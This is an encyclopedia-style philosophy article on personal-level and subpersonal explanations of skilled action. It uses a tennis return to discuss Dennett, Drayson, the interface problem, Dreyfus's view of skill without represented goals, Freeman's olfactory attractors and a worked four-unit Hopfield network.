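# Personal-level and subpersonal explanation of skilled behaviour

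## What personal-level and subpersonal explanations are

Personal-level and subpersonal explanations are two ways to explain what people do. A personal-level explanation cites what the whole agent perceives, believes, wants, intends or knows. A subpersonal explanation cites the states or workings of the agent's parts, such as brain circuits. Philosophers of mind have used the distinction since 1969 and still disagree about where to draw it and how the two kinds of explanation fit together. Skilled behaviour sharpens this disagreement, because skilled people often act well without time to think and can say little about it afterwards.

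A tennis player receives a serve wide to her backhand, and the server runs in behind it. Well under a second after he struck the ball, she has returned it low down the line, past him. A personal-level explanation of her shot is that she saw him coming forward, saw that he had left the line open, and wanted to pass him. A subpersonal explanation describes what happened inside her body. Light on her retinas set off activity in her visual system, which spread through circuits that thousands of earlier returns had altered. Those circuits drove the muscles of her legs, trunk and arm so that the racket met the ball at the right angle. This second explanation refers to neurons and muscles rather than to what she saw and wanted, but both explanations can be true of the same stroke.

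In skilled behaviour, an agent uses an ability she acquired through practice and adapts it to the situation. A blink at a puff of air is not skilled, and neither is a beginner's lucky winning shot. The content of a mental state or representation is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case. If the player believes that the server is coming forward, the content of her belief is that the server is coming forward. A representation is an inner state that stands for something and that the system uses because it stands for that thing. Activity in some patch of her brain might rise and fall with the speed of the ball, but this correlation alone does not make it a representation of speed. It becomes a fair candidate if circuits further along use the activity to time the swing.

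Connection strengths, or weights, are numbers that determine how strongly one unit of a neural network affects another, and learning changes them. In an artificial network, a computer stores these numbers. In a brain, they are a simplified measure of how much one neuron's firing alters another's. One can list every connection strength in a network without saying what, if anything, its parts represent. So even when practice has stored a skill in these strengths, it remains an open question whether the skill involves any representation of the ball, the court or the goal.

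### Dennett's distinction and two readings of it

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction in his book *Content and Consciousness* (1969). He distinguished explanations that concern people, with what they feel and do, from explanations at what he called the "sub-personal level", which concern the brain and nervous system. Pain was one of his examples. Pain explains why someone cries out or snatches a hand from the stove, and it is the person who has the pain, not the nerves that run to and from the hand. In Dennett's view, someone who describes those nerves is no longer talking about pain, however closely the two are connected.

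Psychologists had meanwhile begun to describe parts of people in words normally used for whole people. In *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, the philosopher Zoe Drayson (2012) traces the practice to J. A. Deutsch and F. Attneave, who around 1960 began splitting a capacity such as seeing depth into smaller ones and attributing each to a subsystem that discriminates, evaluates or remembers. Critics objected that a word that applies to a whole may not apply to its parts. Water is wet, for example, but its hydrogen atoms are not. They also objected that such explanations lead to a regress: if an inner judge of depth explains how a person judges depth, something must then explain the inner judge. Dennett later answered that parts of the brain do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing", and that the similarity justifies extending the words to them. The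 regress stops if the subsystems are less clever than the person, and their own parts less clever still, until only mechanism remains.

Drayson interprets the distinction in light of this history. On her account, personal explanations apply psychological terms to whole agents, and subpersonal explanations apply them to agents' parts. She also holds that personal explanations are horizontal and subpersonal ones vertical. A horizontal explanation accounts for an event by earlier events, as when a thrown stone explains a broken window. A vertical explanation accounts for what a thing is like by its components, as when the structure of glass explains the way it shatters. "She saw him coming forward and wanted to pass him" is horizontal because it explains a single stroke by what led up to it. A vertical explanation would break the player's standing ability to return serves into judging the ball's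 flight, choosing a reply and timing the swing.

Drayson's strict definition is tidy, but it leaves out too much. Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, points to explanations that do not fit it. Someone can pick out flying mammals because he knows that bats are the only ones and knows what bats look like. That explanation is plainly personal, yet it cites no earlier events. Cognitive scientists also constantly explain an event in one subsystem by an earlier event in another. The story about retinas, circuits and muscles has this form, so on Drayson's definition it would count as neither personal nor subpersonal. Drayson also requires a subpersonal explanation to use psychological terms, which rules out explanations of skill in terms of connection strengths alone. Dänzer replies that Dennett and most who followed him counted plain neuroscience as subpersonal,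 and that broader usage is more useful here.

The other main reading comes from philosophers whom Drayson groups as the Pittsburgh school, among them John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby. They adopted Wilfrid Sellars's contrast between the "space of reasons" and the "space of causes". On their reading, a personal explanation shows that what someone did made sense given what she believed and wanted, while a subpersonal explanation describes what caused what. For the return of serve, a personal explanation would justify the player's choice of line, and a subpersonal one would trace how her arm came to move. In *Personal and Sub-Personal* (2000), Hornsby presents her position as a defence of what Dennett first meant.

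Drayson doubts that this reading comes from Dennett. In *The personal/subpersonal distinction* (2014), she observes that pain, Dennett's own example of the personal level, is not a reason-giving belief or desire. She also notes that Hornsby explicitly refuses to treat the contrast as one between wholes and parts. But Dennett's 1969 book does not fully support Drayson's reading either. As Dänzer points out, Dennett in that book rejected the practice of attributing beliefs and inferences to subsystems, and he accepted it only in 1978.

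On any reading, the distinction is between kinds of explanation, and it does not follow that there are two matching kinds of inner state. A belief cited in a personal explanation might be the same state as a computational state cited in a subpersonal one. Some states cited in subpersonal explanations have no everyday counterpart. Early vision turns differences in light intensity into edges, for example, but the tennis player has no beliefs about the equations involved. Stephen Stich called such states "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief, but many writers now call them "subpersonal states". This change in usage causes confusion in discussions of movement. Uriah Kriegel, for instance, wrote that representations in the brain's dorsal visual stream, a pathway that guides action, are subpersonal, while those in the ventral stream are potentially personal. Drayson replies that theories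 of both streams are subpersonal, and that Kriegel has found a difference between states that match conscious perception and states that do not.

### The interface problem

In 2005, José Luis Bermúdez gave the name "interface problem" to the question of how the two accounts of the tennis stroke relate to each other. Jurjako (2025), in *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?*, quotes his formulation of the problem as how explanations by beliefs and desires "mesh" with explanations by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. The interface problem concerns explanations, unlike the mind-body problem, which is about what minds are made of. A person could solve either problem without solving the other.

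Drayson's 2024 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lays out the main answers. One is to break a capacity into simpler ones. Her example is working memory, which we use to hold a telephone number in mind or follow directions. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch divided it into a store that rehearses speech-like sounds, a sketchpad for visual and spatial material, and an executive that coordinates them. Later work divided those components again. A psychologist could break down returning a serve in the same way, until the remaining tasks were simple enough for neurons to perform and could be described without psychological terms.

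Jerry Fodor answered that inner symbols mirror thoughts. When a person reasons her way to a decision, symbols with the same contents as her thoughts follow one another inside her according to rules, and neurons realise the symbols as voltages realise the ones and zeros in a computer. This is a stronger claim about the brain than breaking a capacity down into parts requires. If the player meant to go down the line, then on Fodor's view something in her carried that content and helped to cause the stroke. An explanation that only breaks the capacity down has to identify parts that together produce a good return, but none of them has to be her intention. Experiments that failed to find any inner state with the content of her goal would therefore count against Fodor's view but not against that kind of explanation.

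Others would explain the personal level directly in terms of neurons. On this approach, "she wanted to pass him" refers to a complex pattern that emerges from the interactions of many neurons, with no separate layer of functions or symbols between the pattern and the cells. This is similar to the view that learned connection strengths explain skill completely, though one can explain a pattern by its elements and still think the pattern worth describing.

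Autonomists, including the Pittsburgh philosophers, answer that there is no scientific solution to look for. They hold that when an explanation makes an action intelligible by the agent's reasons, nothing neuroscientists discover could replace or confirm it. McDowell's view of skill as the exercise of a subject's concepts is autonomist in this sense. Jurjako (2024), in *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?*, objects that autonomists cannot explain the "sub" in "subpersonal". He argues that if brain processes have no content, they differ from the absorption of water through the skin only in their chemistry, and no one calls osmosis subpersonal. He adds that neuroscientists routinely explain things by ascribing beliefs and predictions to the brain. An autonomist can reply to the first point that some processes enable a person to see and act, while osmosis through the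 skin does not. The appeal to scientific practice is stronger but not decisive, because an autonomist can treat the scientists' "beliefs" as a technical term for probabilities that neurons encode, and Jurjako himself grants that they are not the beliefs we ascribe to people.

Jurjako's 2025 paper explores a more conciliatory approach based on the work of the vision scientist David Marr. Marr analysed a system by asking what task it performs and why, by what steps it performs it, and what tissue carries out those steps. Personal-level psychology might identify the task, and neuroscience might explain the rest. Bermúdez had doubted that this would work outside specialised systems with a sharply defined job. In a return of serve, for example, getting the racket to the ball is such a job, but choosing where to hit the ball is not obviously one, since anything the player knows about her opponent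 might be relevant. Jurjako replies by appealing to active inference, a theory on which the whole brain has a single overall task of predicting its inputs and acting to keep prediction errors low, so the reply depends on that theory being right.

### Whether the answers share one distinction

Drayson holds that autonomists and functionalists are answering different questions, so their answers don't compete. Functionalists hold that what makes a state a belief or a desire is its causal role. In her view, they decompose the mind to explain how whole agents relate to their parts, while autonomists explain how reasons relate to causes, and only the functionalists are discussing the personal and the subpersonal.

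Dänzer tries to define the distinction in a way that everyone could accept. He therefore wants a "thin" version, which has no contested theory of mind built into it, rather than a "thick" version, which does. Sorting statements by their grammatical subject fails because "She is in such-and-such a neural state" has a whole person as its subject but is clearly subpersonal. Sorting them by what they are about comes closer, but some functionalists think "She meant to go down the line" means the same as "Some inner state of hers, with the content that the ball goes down the line, is playing the part of an intention", and so is about the same thing. If they are right, both statements would be personal and subpersonal at once.

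Dänzer's solution is to ask what a statement is *transparently* about. A statement is transparently about something if any speaker who fully understood the statement, and had the concept of that thing, would find it obvious that the statement was about it. A statement is personal if it is transparently about a person's mental events or intentional actions, and subpersonal if it is transparently about her parts or internal organisation. Even if the functionalists are right about the two sentences, they are not obviously right, so the sentence about what she meant stays personal and the one about her inner state stays subpersonal. McDowell and Fodor could both accept this classification and keep their other disagreements. Sports talk is a little harder to classify, because a sentence like "Muscle memory took over" appears to be about a part of the player, but few who say it have her muscles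 in mind.

A conference abstract, *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion by rereading Dennett. His 1969 book is autonomist about pain but close to Fodor on reasons. Dennett wrote that a reason is my real reason because one of the information-processing events that cause my action has that reason's content. He also replaced the everyday notion of awareness with two technical ones, only one of which requires that the person could report what she is aware of. A player who adjusts to the server's run but cannot say that she noticed it would be aware of it only in the other sense. The abstract concludes that the original distinction was neutral, that autonomists and their opponents are real competitors, and that there are several legitimate ways of relating the two levels. The quotations support the claim about neutrality, but give weaker support to the claim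 about legitimacy, since Dennett could have taken different positions on the three topics and been wrong about some of them.

In *The personal and the subpersonal* (2025), Marko Jurjako and Sam Wilkinson make a pragmatist proposal and assess it against three desiderata. Wilkinson had earlier, in *Levels and kinds of explanation* (2014), traced different kinds of explanation to the different concerns of the people asking for them, with personal explanations answering a particular sort of "why" question. A coach and a physiologist who both ask why a player went down the line may want to know different things.

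### Tests for what belongs to the person

Even with an agreed definition, philosophers need a way to decide which of the things happening in the player are hers and which belong only to her parts. They have proposed several tests, and her stroke does better on some than on others.

The most familiar test is consciousness. By this test, seeing the ball probably counts as something the player herself does, choosing the line is doubtful if she was not aware of choosing, and tilting the racket face almost certainly does not count. But the test also excludes much that everyone wants to count as personal. Drayson's encyclopedia entry gives the examples of the belief that oranges are not green, which most people hold without ever having considered it, and English speakers' ability to put "cute old purple house" in the right order without knowing that there is an order. *The unbearable lightness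 of the personal, explanatory level* likewise treats conscious experience as unnecessary to the idea of a personal level. A stroke should not stop counting as the player's own action merely because it was quick.

The tennis player's return does better if the criterion is integration into behaviour, on which a state or capacity counts as the person's if it connects in the right way with the rest of what she does. Her return easily meets this criterion, because she would have played it deep if the server had stayed back, and might have blocked it if her wrist had been sore. But it is hard to say how much connection is enough, and whether reflex-like responses qualify. An experiment by Yi Jiang and colleagues (2006) raises the same difficulty. They showed nude images to one eye while rapidly changing patterns shown to the other kept the images out of awareness, yet people's attention still shifted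 in line with their sexual preferences. Some say that the participants must have seen the images. Others, including Ian Phillips, reply that such a reflexive shift of attention belongs to a subsystem and not to the person. A fast return of serve lies somewhere between such a shift and a considered chess move, so a strict enough standard of integration could exclude it.

Ordinary usage gives a clearer answer. Westfall, in *Constructing Persons* (2022), counts a psychological state as personal if it corresponds to one of the kinds that everyday psychology recognises. Spectators say that a player saw the gap and went for it, or that she has a fine return, but not that she computed the edges of the ball. By this test, her seeing, aiming and skill are personal, and the edge detection is not. The test is easy to apply, but everyday talk could be wrong about what goes on in fast action, and anyone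 who suspects that it is will not be persuaded by how spectators speak.

Responsibility is the most demanding criterion for the personal level, since it requires a person to be a rational, reflective agent who can answer for what she does. A player's coach can praise her decision to go down the line and ask her to defend it, so her choice of target seems to meet this criterion. He would hardly ask her to defend the last few degrees of wrist angle, though he might blame her for not practising. This notion of a person also excludes infants, other animals and machines. Most cognitive scientists use a looser one, and de Pinedo and Noble (2008), in *Beyond persons*, drop the requirement of rationality altogether. They distinguish explanations of how an agent interacts with its environment from explanations of the physical or computational conditions that make those interactions possible, and they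 apply the distinction to any agent, living or artificial.

The tests give the same result at the extremes. For example, none of them classes edge detection as the player's own act. They give different results for the fast, appropriate, unreported choice of where to hit the ball, which is the part of the stroke that makes it skilled.

### Causing, explaining and representing

People arguing about such a stroke often fail to distinguish three questions: whether mechanisms cause the whole performance, whether those mechanisms explain all of it, and whether the performer represents her goal. Answering one does not settle the others.

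Physical events in a player's nerves and muscles may cause every movement of her racket. Donald Davidson accepted that actions in general have such physical causes. He held that the states we cite as someone's reasons are identical with states that a science could describe, but he still thought that explanation by reasons was irreducible. McDowell and Hornsby agree that it is irreducible but reject the identity. People who disagree about explanation therefore agree that an unbroken causal chain runs from the player's retina to her racket.

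Whether mechanisms explain everything depends partly on what needs explaining. Bermúdez observes that people can transfer money by a signature, a spoken command or a tap on a screen, and that these movements have nothing in common except that each transfers money. Similarly, the player can pass the server with a forehand or backhand slice, drive or lob, using different muscles each time. Even a flawless neuron-by-neuron account of each stroke might not show why she would still have passed him if the serve had gone to her forehand. A defender of mechanisms can answer that circuits also have general descriptions, and that a good enough account of how hers work would cover all these strokes together. But the defender has to support that answer in detail, and pointing out that neurons caused the stroke is not enough.

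Whether a skilled player represents a goal is a separate question from whether her action should be explained at the personal or the subpersonal level. Fodor thought that computational mechanisms explain intelligent action by means of inner representations, including representations of goals. Someone else might hold that practice has tuned the player's circuits so well that no state in her represents the ball's going down the line, and conclude that talk of what she was trying to do explains nothing. A third view denies that she represents a goal but insists that she, and not her brain, returned the serve, and that she did so in response to what the situation called for. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held a view of this third kind.

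## Dreyfus's view of skill as trained response without a represented goal

Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, argues that people can acquire and exercise skills without representing their goals in either the mind or the brain. He draws on the phenomenology of Maurice Merleau-Ponty, which describes experience from the point of view of the person having it. Dreyfus says that a tennis player who is playing well responds to the court, the ball and her opponent without experiencing herself as picturing a result and then moving her arm to bring it about. He calls this kind of fluent activity, done without deliberating, absorbed coping.

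Dreyfus opposes the account on which a person weighs her beliefs and desires, forms an intention, and moves to carry it out. He accepts that people act this way when they are learning or when something goes wrong. In *Hubert Dreyfus*, White illustrates Dreyfus's complaint by comparing philosophers who start from deliberation to someone who tries to find out how a running engine works by looking under the bonnet of a broken-down car.

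### The five stages

Dreyfus bases his case on a description, worked out with his brother Stuart, of how adults learn a skill from an instructor. He follows learners of driving and chess through five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise.

A novice follows rules about features he can recognise without experience. The learner driver changes into second gear when the speedometer needle reaches ten miles an hour. The chess novice memorises a value for each piece and exchanges pieces whenever he would capture more value than he loses. Such rules work badly on their own. Dreyfus points out in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition* that a car stalls if the driver changes up too soon on a hill, and that an opponent can offer a sacrifice to trap a player who always exchanges for points.

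An advanced beginner has seen enough examples to recognise things that nobody can define exactly. When driving, he changes gear by the sound of the engine, shifting up when it races and down when it strains. In chess, he recognises when his opponent's king's side is weak and follows the maxim to attack it.

Soon the learner recognises more features than he can attend to. He becomes competent by choosing a plan that determines which features matter. A competent driver leaving the motorway on a curved slip road considers his speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in, then decides whether to ease off the accelerator, take his foot off it or brake. A competent chess player who has decided to attack the king ignores the weaknesses that the attack opens in her own position. Because they chose their plans without a rule, these learners feel responsible for the result. The driver is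 shaken if the car begins to skid, and the chess player feels a mistake in the pit of her stomach. Dreyfus thinks that they cannot progress without this emotional involvement. Successes and failures that matter to the learner strengthen some responses and inhibit others, until trained responses to particular kinds of situation replace the rules.

A proficient performer sees immediately what needs doing but still has to work out how to do it. On a wet day, the proficient driver feels that he is going into the curve too fast and then decides whether to brake. The proficient chess player sees that she should attack and then calculates the moves. An expert also sees immediately how to act. An expert driver's foot comes off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount without her comparing alternatives. Practice has divided situations that used to look alike into smaller classes,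 each with its own response. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position. He also observes that excellent players can make a move every five to ten seconds with little loss of quality. He thinks this leaves them almost no time for analysis, a claim others have since tested.

These stages describe what learning is like for the learner, and an expert who is not aware of following rules might still follow them quickly and unconsciously. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, Dreyfus gives some evidence against the simplest version of this suggestion, that experts just follow the beginner's rules faster. Air Force instructors taught beginning pilots a fixed order for scanning their instruments, and believed that they still used it themselves. When psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements in simulated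 flight, they found that the order varied with the situation and seemed to follow no rule. The instructors might still have been following a more complicated rule that nobody had identified, and they presumably still had the goal of flying the aircraft safely.

White raises a difficulty about experts who keep learning. Dreyfus held that an expert who follows a coach's advice drops back to mere competence until the new technique becomes fluent. He would also call a player an expert if she had never learned a forehand and chopped at every ball, as long as she always responded intuitively with the best chop available. By this standard, a player who spends a winter rebuilding her forehand becomes less expert for a while, even though this is the kind of thing dedicated players do. White suggests that such deliberate practice has a place in Dreyfus's account because it later allows a wider range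 of fluent coping.

### The intentional arc

If an expert is not applying rules, her past experience must affect what she does in some other way. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, appealed to association. He held that someone who sees the front of an object expects its back to be like the backs of things he has seen before, because the object reminds him of them. Merleau-Ponty objected that any two experiences are similar in many respects, so a present experience could call up the relevant memories only if the person had already recognised what kind of thing he was looking at, which is what the memories were supposed to explain.

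Merleau-Ponty's alternative is that experience changes how things look. A practised tennis player sees an opening down the line, and this prompts her stroke. In his vocabulary, the situation "solicits" the response. She does not first see a neutral arrangement of lines and bodies and then remember earlier points. If the response turns out badly, she comes to perceive finer differences between situations, which prompt finer responses. He called this feedback loop between a person and her surroundings the intentional arc.

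Dreyfus explains that even the look of a chair depends on the perceiver's body and its history. A European, unlike a flamingo, is drawn to sit in chairs because her knees bend the right way, she has learned to sit, and she grew up among people who use chairs.

Dreyfus wanted to show that a physical system could work like this, and he found a model in feed-forward neural networks. In such a network, activity passes from a layer of input units through one or more hidden layers to a layer of output units. During training, a procedure called back-propagation compares the network's output with the one the trainer wants, and changes each connection strength according to how much that connection contributed to the error. After training, inputs similar to the training examples produce similar outputs. All the examples adjust the same connection strengths, so the network stores no record of individual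 examples that could be retrieved when a new input arrives.

This also lets Dreyfus avoid the problem of similarity. Suppose a trainer teaches a network to pair chess positions with moves. The network will still produce an output for a position that was not in its training. If that output is close to the move for some familiar position, the network has treated the two positions as similar without anyone specifying in what respect. An expert player could work in the same way, which would explain how she can carry out what looks like a long-range strategy. If she responds to each position in a way that has worked before, her play will achieve her earlier objectives even if she no longer has them as goals.

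Dreyfus adds that an expert brings expectations to a situation. He says that in more sophisticated networks, earlier inputs have already put the hidden units into some state of activity, and the output depends on both that state and the new input. Such a network is not purely feed-forward, because it needs connections that carry activity from one moment to the next. This correction barely affects his argument, since learning still consists in changes to connection strengths.

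A bigger gap in the argument is that a network without stored memories can still have representations. It might keep no trace of any particular chess game but have a pattern of hidden activity that represents a weak king's side, and later layers might use the pattern because it represents that.

### Maximal grip

Dreyfus himself raises a problem about learning. If a player corrects her stroke when the result is unsatisfactory, it seems she must already have represented a satisfactory result to compare it with. He answers with Merleau-Ponty's idea of maximal grip, the body's tendency to bring its situation closer to an optimum.

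In an art gallery, for example, people move back and forth until they can take in both a whole picture and its details. They do not first calculate the best distance. Standing too close or too far away feels wrong, and that feeling makes them step back or forward. People also adjust their hold on an object until they have a good grip, usually without thinking.

Dreyfus illustrates this view with a tennis swing. A beginner, or a good player on a bad day, tries to watch the ball, keep the racket perpendicular to the court and hit squarely. An expert absorbed in the game feels her arm going up and the racket being drawn to the right angle, though she need not be aware of the angle itself. Her movement completes what Dreyfus calls a gestalt, an organised whole made up of the court, the oncoming ball and her running opponent. When her situation departs from the optimum, she feels a tension that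 the movement relieves. She senses only whether she is getting closer to the optimum or further away, and could not have described the optimum in advance.

Dreyfus compares a tennis stroke to the formation of a soap bubble. The film starts out deformed, each bit responds to the forces around it, and the whole ends up as a sphere. Nothing in the film represents a sphere, and the final shape plays no part in causing the movements that produce it. In the same way, he argues, the player's arm and racket can reach the right position even though neither she nor her brain represents it. He adds that she could not represent how to turn her racket, because she does not know what she does when she returns the ball.

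A player's inability to describe the angle of her racket doesn't show that the angle is unrepresented, because her motor system may still represent it. Webber (2002) argues more generally in *Doing without representation* that Dreyfus's considerations show at most that action is possible without conceptual representations, and that representations need not be conceptual.

Dreyfus also admits that relieving tension does not explain all absorbed coping. In a note to *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, he calls the idea an oversimplification and gives conversation as an exception. He says the model best fits the basic skills people use to get around in the world. Even with these skills, a person usually finds herself in a new situation before reaching equilibrium in the old one. A tennis player who has just hit a good return, for example, already has to move for the next ball.

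Dreyfus uses the children's game of "hot" and "cold" to show what the soap bubble analogy leaves unexplained. The searcher can find a hidden object by following clues without knowing where they lead, but the player who gives the clues has to know where the object is. If the tennis player's sense of getting warmer works like these clues, then it seems that something in her brain must already represent the place she is heading for. Merleau-Ponty could think of no brain mechanism that would work without such a representation, and he called the phenomenon magical.

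Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from its successes and failures, offers a partial answer. Dreyfus cites a simulation by Eiji Mizutani and Stuart Dreyfus (1998) that used model-free learning. The system learned by trial and error which actions led to success, and was neither given a model of its environment for planning nor told to build one. According to Dreyfus, the simulated learner gradually developed the equivalent of a sense of how well it was doing at each moment, and did not need to represent the goal. But the researchers had decided what counted as success, so they knew where the object was during training. For an animal, Dreyfus says, satisfaction takes the place of the researchers' definition of success. He still needed a mechanism that could give a moving body a direction, and he turned to neuroscience to find one.

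### Freeman's attractors

*The Physiology of Perception* (Freeman 1991) describes experiments on how animals recognise smells. Walter Freeman, a neurobiologist at Berkeley, and his colleagues attached a grid of 60 to 64 electrodes to each animal's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives signals from the nose. They then trained the animals, often rabbits, to recognise several odours and respond to them, for instance by licking. When a rabbit inhaled a familiar scent, the irregular electrical activity across the bulb became more regular for a fraction of a second. The shape of the wave shared across the bulb changed from sniff to sniff, even for the same scent, but the pattern of where the wave was strong and weak stayed the same for each scent.

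These maps depended on what the animal had learned. One rabbit had a stable map for the smell of sawdust, but after it learned to recognise banana, sawdust produced a different map. The maps also changed when the researchers altered the reward associated with a scent. If the bulb merely registered the chemicals in the air, the map for sawdust should have stayed the same.

Freeman explains the results by Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons that fire together become stronger. With the help of a reward, training on a scent joins the neurons that respond to it into an assembly. Each sniff excites only a few of the receptors for that scent, and not always the same ones, but a signal that reaches any part of the assembly quickly spreads to the rest.

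Freeman describes what happens next using the idea of an attractor, a pattern of behaviour into which a system settles. The starting conditions that lead to an attractor are its basin. A ball placed anywhere on the side of a bowl, for example, will roll to the bottom. Freeman thinks that the olfactory system has one attractor for every odour the animal can discriminate, and that learning a new odour slightly changes all the others. Part of his evidence is a computer model of the olfactory system, whose activity formed distinct shapes when he plotted it.

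Dreyfus extends this from smelling to moving. He asks us to suppose that satisfying and frustrating experiences on the court have shaped an energy landscape in the player's sensory-motor system, with hills for higher-energy states and valleys for lower-energy ones. What she sees puts the system on the side of a particular valley. The system then causes movements that bring its state closer to the bottom, and she feels this as a tension that draws her towards the right stroke. The slope gives the system a direction at every point, so it can reach the lowest place without representing where that is, as a river does when it runs down a hill. In terms of the children's game, the player can sense which movement would make her hotter, although nobody knows where the hottest point is.

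In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus presents this as Freeman's theory of skilled behaviour, but the companion paper makes clear that the application to action is his own. The experiments in Freeman's article concern smell recognition, and none tests how a brain controls an arm. Freeman's attractors also do not behave quite like valleys. They are chaotic, so the activity keeps changing without ever exactly repeating itself, whereas a ball in a valley comes to rest at the bottom. Dreyfus has therefore described how a brain might guide a stroke without representing its goal. This answers the charge that such guidance would be magic, but recordings from rabbits' olfactory bulbs cannot establish that tennis players' brains work this way.

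### A four-unit network

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how learned connections can draw a system to an end state. It is a type that John Hopfield introduced in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), which recovers a whole stored pattern from a large enough part of it. Unlike Freeman's model, it has no chaotic activity. The rules below follow Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, except that they also divide each connection strength by the number of units, which only changes the scale.

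Each of the four units is either firing (+1) or silent (−1). Let the pattern to be stored be p = (+1, +1, −1, −1). The connection strength between two different units i and j is the product of their values in the pattern:

w_ij = p_i p_j

No unit has a connection to itself. Units 1 and 2 have the same value, as do units 3 and 4, so the connection within each pair is +1. The other four connections are −1.

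The energy of any state x measures how badly it fits these connections:

E = −(the sum of w_ij x_i x_j over all pairs of units)

In the stored pattern, each of the six pairs contributes +1 to the sum, so the energy is −6. Flipping the last unit gives (+1, +1, −1, +1). The three pairs that include unit 4 now contribute −1 each, while the other three still contribute +1, so the sum is 0 and the energy rises to 0.

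To update a unit, multiply the state of every other unit by its connection to that unit, add up the results, and give the unit the sign of the total. For unit 4 the total is

(−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) = −3

so unit 4 switches to −1. This one update restores the stored pattern and brings the energy back to −6. Updating the other units first would have changed nothing, because their totals are +1, +1 and −1, which match the states they are already in. An update can never raise the energy. The part of the energy that involves a given unit is minus its state times its total, and this is lowest when the two have the same sign.

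The mirror-image pattern (−1, −1, +1, +1) is also an attractor, although nobody stored it. Reversing every unit leaves the product for each pair unchanged, so the energy is again −6. If three units differ from the stored pattern, the network settles into the mirror image. If two differ, the energy is +2, and the network can end up in either pattern depending on which unit changes first.

There is some reason to think that the stored pattern is a goal the network represents. Anyone who knows the six connection strengths can work out the pattern, though not which of its two mirror images the trainer stored. If the trainer had stored a different pattern, the network would have settled somewhere else. The connection strengths therefore carry information about the end state and steer the network towards it.

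But while the network is in the state (+1, +1, −1, +1), no unit or group of units represents the completed pattern, and the network does not compare its present state with a copy of that pattern. Unit 4 changes because of the three numbers acting on it at that moment, much as a bit of soap film moves because of the forces around it. The pattern's mirror image is also an attractor, so if every attractor were a represented goal, this network would have a goal that no one had trained it to reach. Yampolskaya and Mehta describe other unwanted attractors in larger networks, including mixtures of several stored patterns. A tendency to end up in a state is therefore not enough to make that state a goal.

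Dreyfus concedes that an attractor is a representation "only in the very weak sense" that it incorporates past experience and leads to action on the basis of it. This concession barely weakens his view, because a callus on a player's racket hand also incorporates past experience and affects how she plays, and no one thinks it represents anything. Freeman, whom Dreyfus quotes in the companion paper, likewise denied that the patterns in the cortex represent stimuli, and said they give the meanings that stimuli have for the individual.

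Dreyfus also argues that an attractor could not be a representation in any stronger sense. He says that no one could be conscious of the knowledge it embodies, so it cannot be a conscious or an unconscious representation. This follows only if every unconscious representation could become conscious. Many vision scientists would reject that assumption, since they take the subdoxastic states of early vision to be representations that cannot become conscious.

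An attractor in a tennis player's brain would count as a representation in the full sense if, for instance, it corresponded to the ball going down the line whichever stroke she played, and if other processes used it to plan the next shot or detect an error. The four-unit network has no such processes. A brain may well have them, but the soap bubble analogy and Freeman's rabbit studies can't show whether it does.

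### Why coping still counts as action

Dreyfus holds that the player is really acting even if her brain is only settling into a valley. The American philosopher John Searle had argued that moving one's arm differs from having an electrode in the brain move it because one experiences an intention as causing the movement. Dreyfus replies that a person can be passive in two ways. She can be compelled to move, as by the electrode, in which case she is not an agent at all, or she can let herself be moved by the tensions she feels, as she does on the tennis court.

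Dreyfus gives two conditions under which a person in flow experiences her movements as actions. She must be in control of them, in the sense that she can stop if she wills to. The gestalt that she and her situation form must also cause them, so that she experiences the situation as drawing the appropriate action out of her. When fluent coping breaks down, or when she is learning something new, Searle's conditions apply instead, and she wills a movement to bring about a result.

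Both of Dreyfus's conditions require a subject who can stop the action and to whom the situation looks a certain way. A soap bubble meets neither condition, so it resembles skilled action only in not representing its end state. The four-unit network meets neither condition either. A player's blink at a puff of air fails the first condition because she cannot stop it. Her return of serve can meet both, however little she thinks about it.

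Dreyfus can therefore explain why the player passed her opponent by saying that the opponent had left the line open. He agrees with Searle that her action can succeed or fail, and that success means making the world match what she would want if she thought about it. He says coping can be "purposive without the agent entertaining a purpose". According to White, he also accepts as partly right the suggestion that she represents a broad aim, such as winning the point, but he objects that this aim leaves out the particular spin, angle and timing that make the stroke skilled. This concession makes his position easier to defend, but it also means that some represented goal may be present in the background of absorbed coping.

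Dreyfus uses the brain mechanism only to show that the player's experience could have a physical basis. He says that her sense of tension would be *correlated* with her sensory-motor system relaxing towards a low-energy state, but he still describes the action in terms of what she feels and can do.

### The problem of generalisation

Although Dreyfus relies on neural networks as models of learning, he doubts that a network without a human body could learn human skills. To do so, it would have to treat the same situations as similar as people do. But any two things resemble each other in indefinitely many ways, and a set of training examples does not determine which of these resemblances the network will respond to.

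Suppose someone trains a network to predict the direction of serves, using film of matches all played on sunny afternoons. It does well on more film of the same kind but badly on matches played under floodlights, because it has been relying on the server's shadow. Its designer would say that it had failed to generalise. Dreyfus points out that one could equally say it had generalised successfully all along, but from a different similarity than the designer intended, and that the difference had only now become apparent.

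People face the same abundance of similarities, yet they mostly generalise alike. Dreyfus attributes this to three constraints. The first is the structure of the brain, which gives everyone certain ways of perceiving from the start. The second is the order and frequency of experiences, which depend on the body. For example, things within reach attract a child's attention early and often, and how she can grasp them becomes an obvious way to see them as alike. The third is what counts as success. An agent learns to treat responses as similar when they lead to similar satisfactions, and for Merleau-Ponty the most basic satisfaction is the sense of equilibrium that comes with coping well.

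A disembodied network has no front or back, no up or down, no preference for moving forwards, and no emotional response to its failures. Dreyfus thinks its judgements of similarity and relevance are overwhelmingly unlikely to match people's. In the earlier paper, he concludes that networks can simulate how brains acquire skills, but will not acquire *our* skills until someone puts them into robots with bodies like ours.

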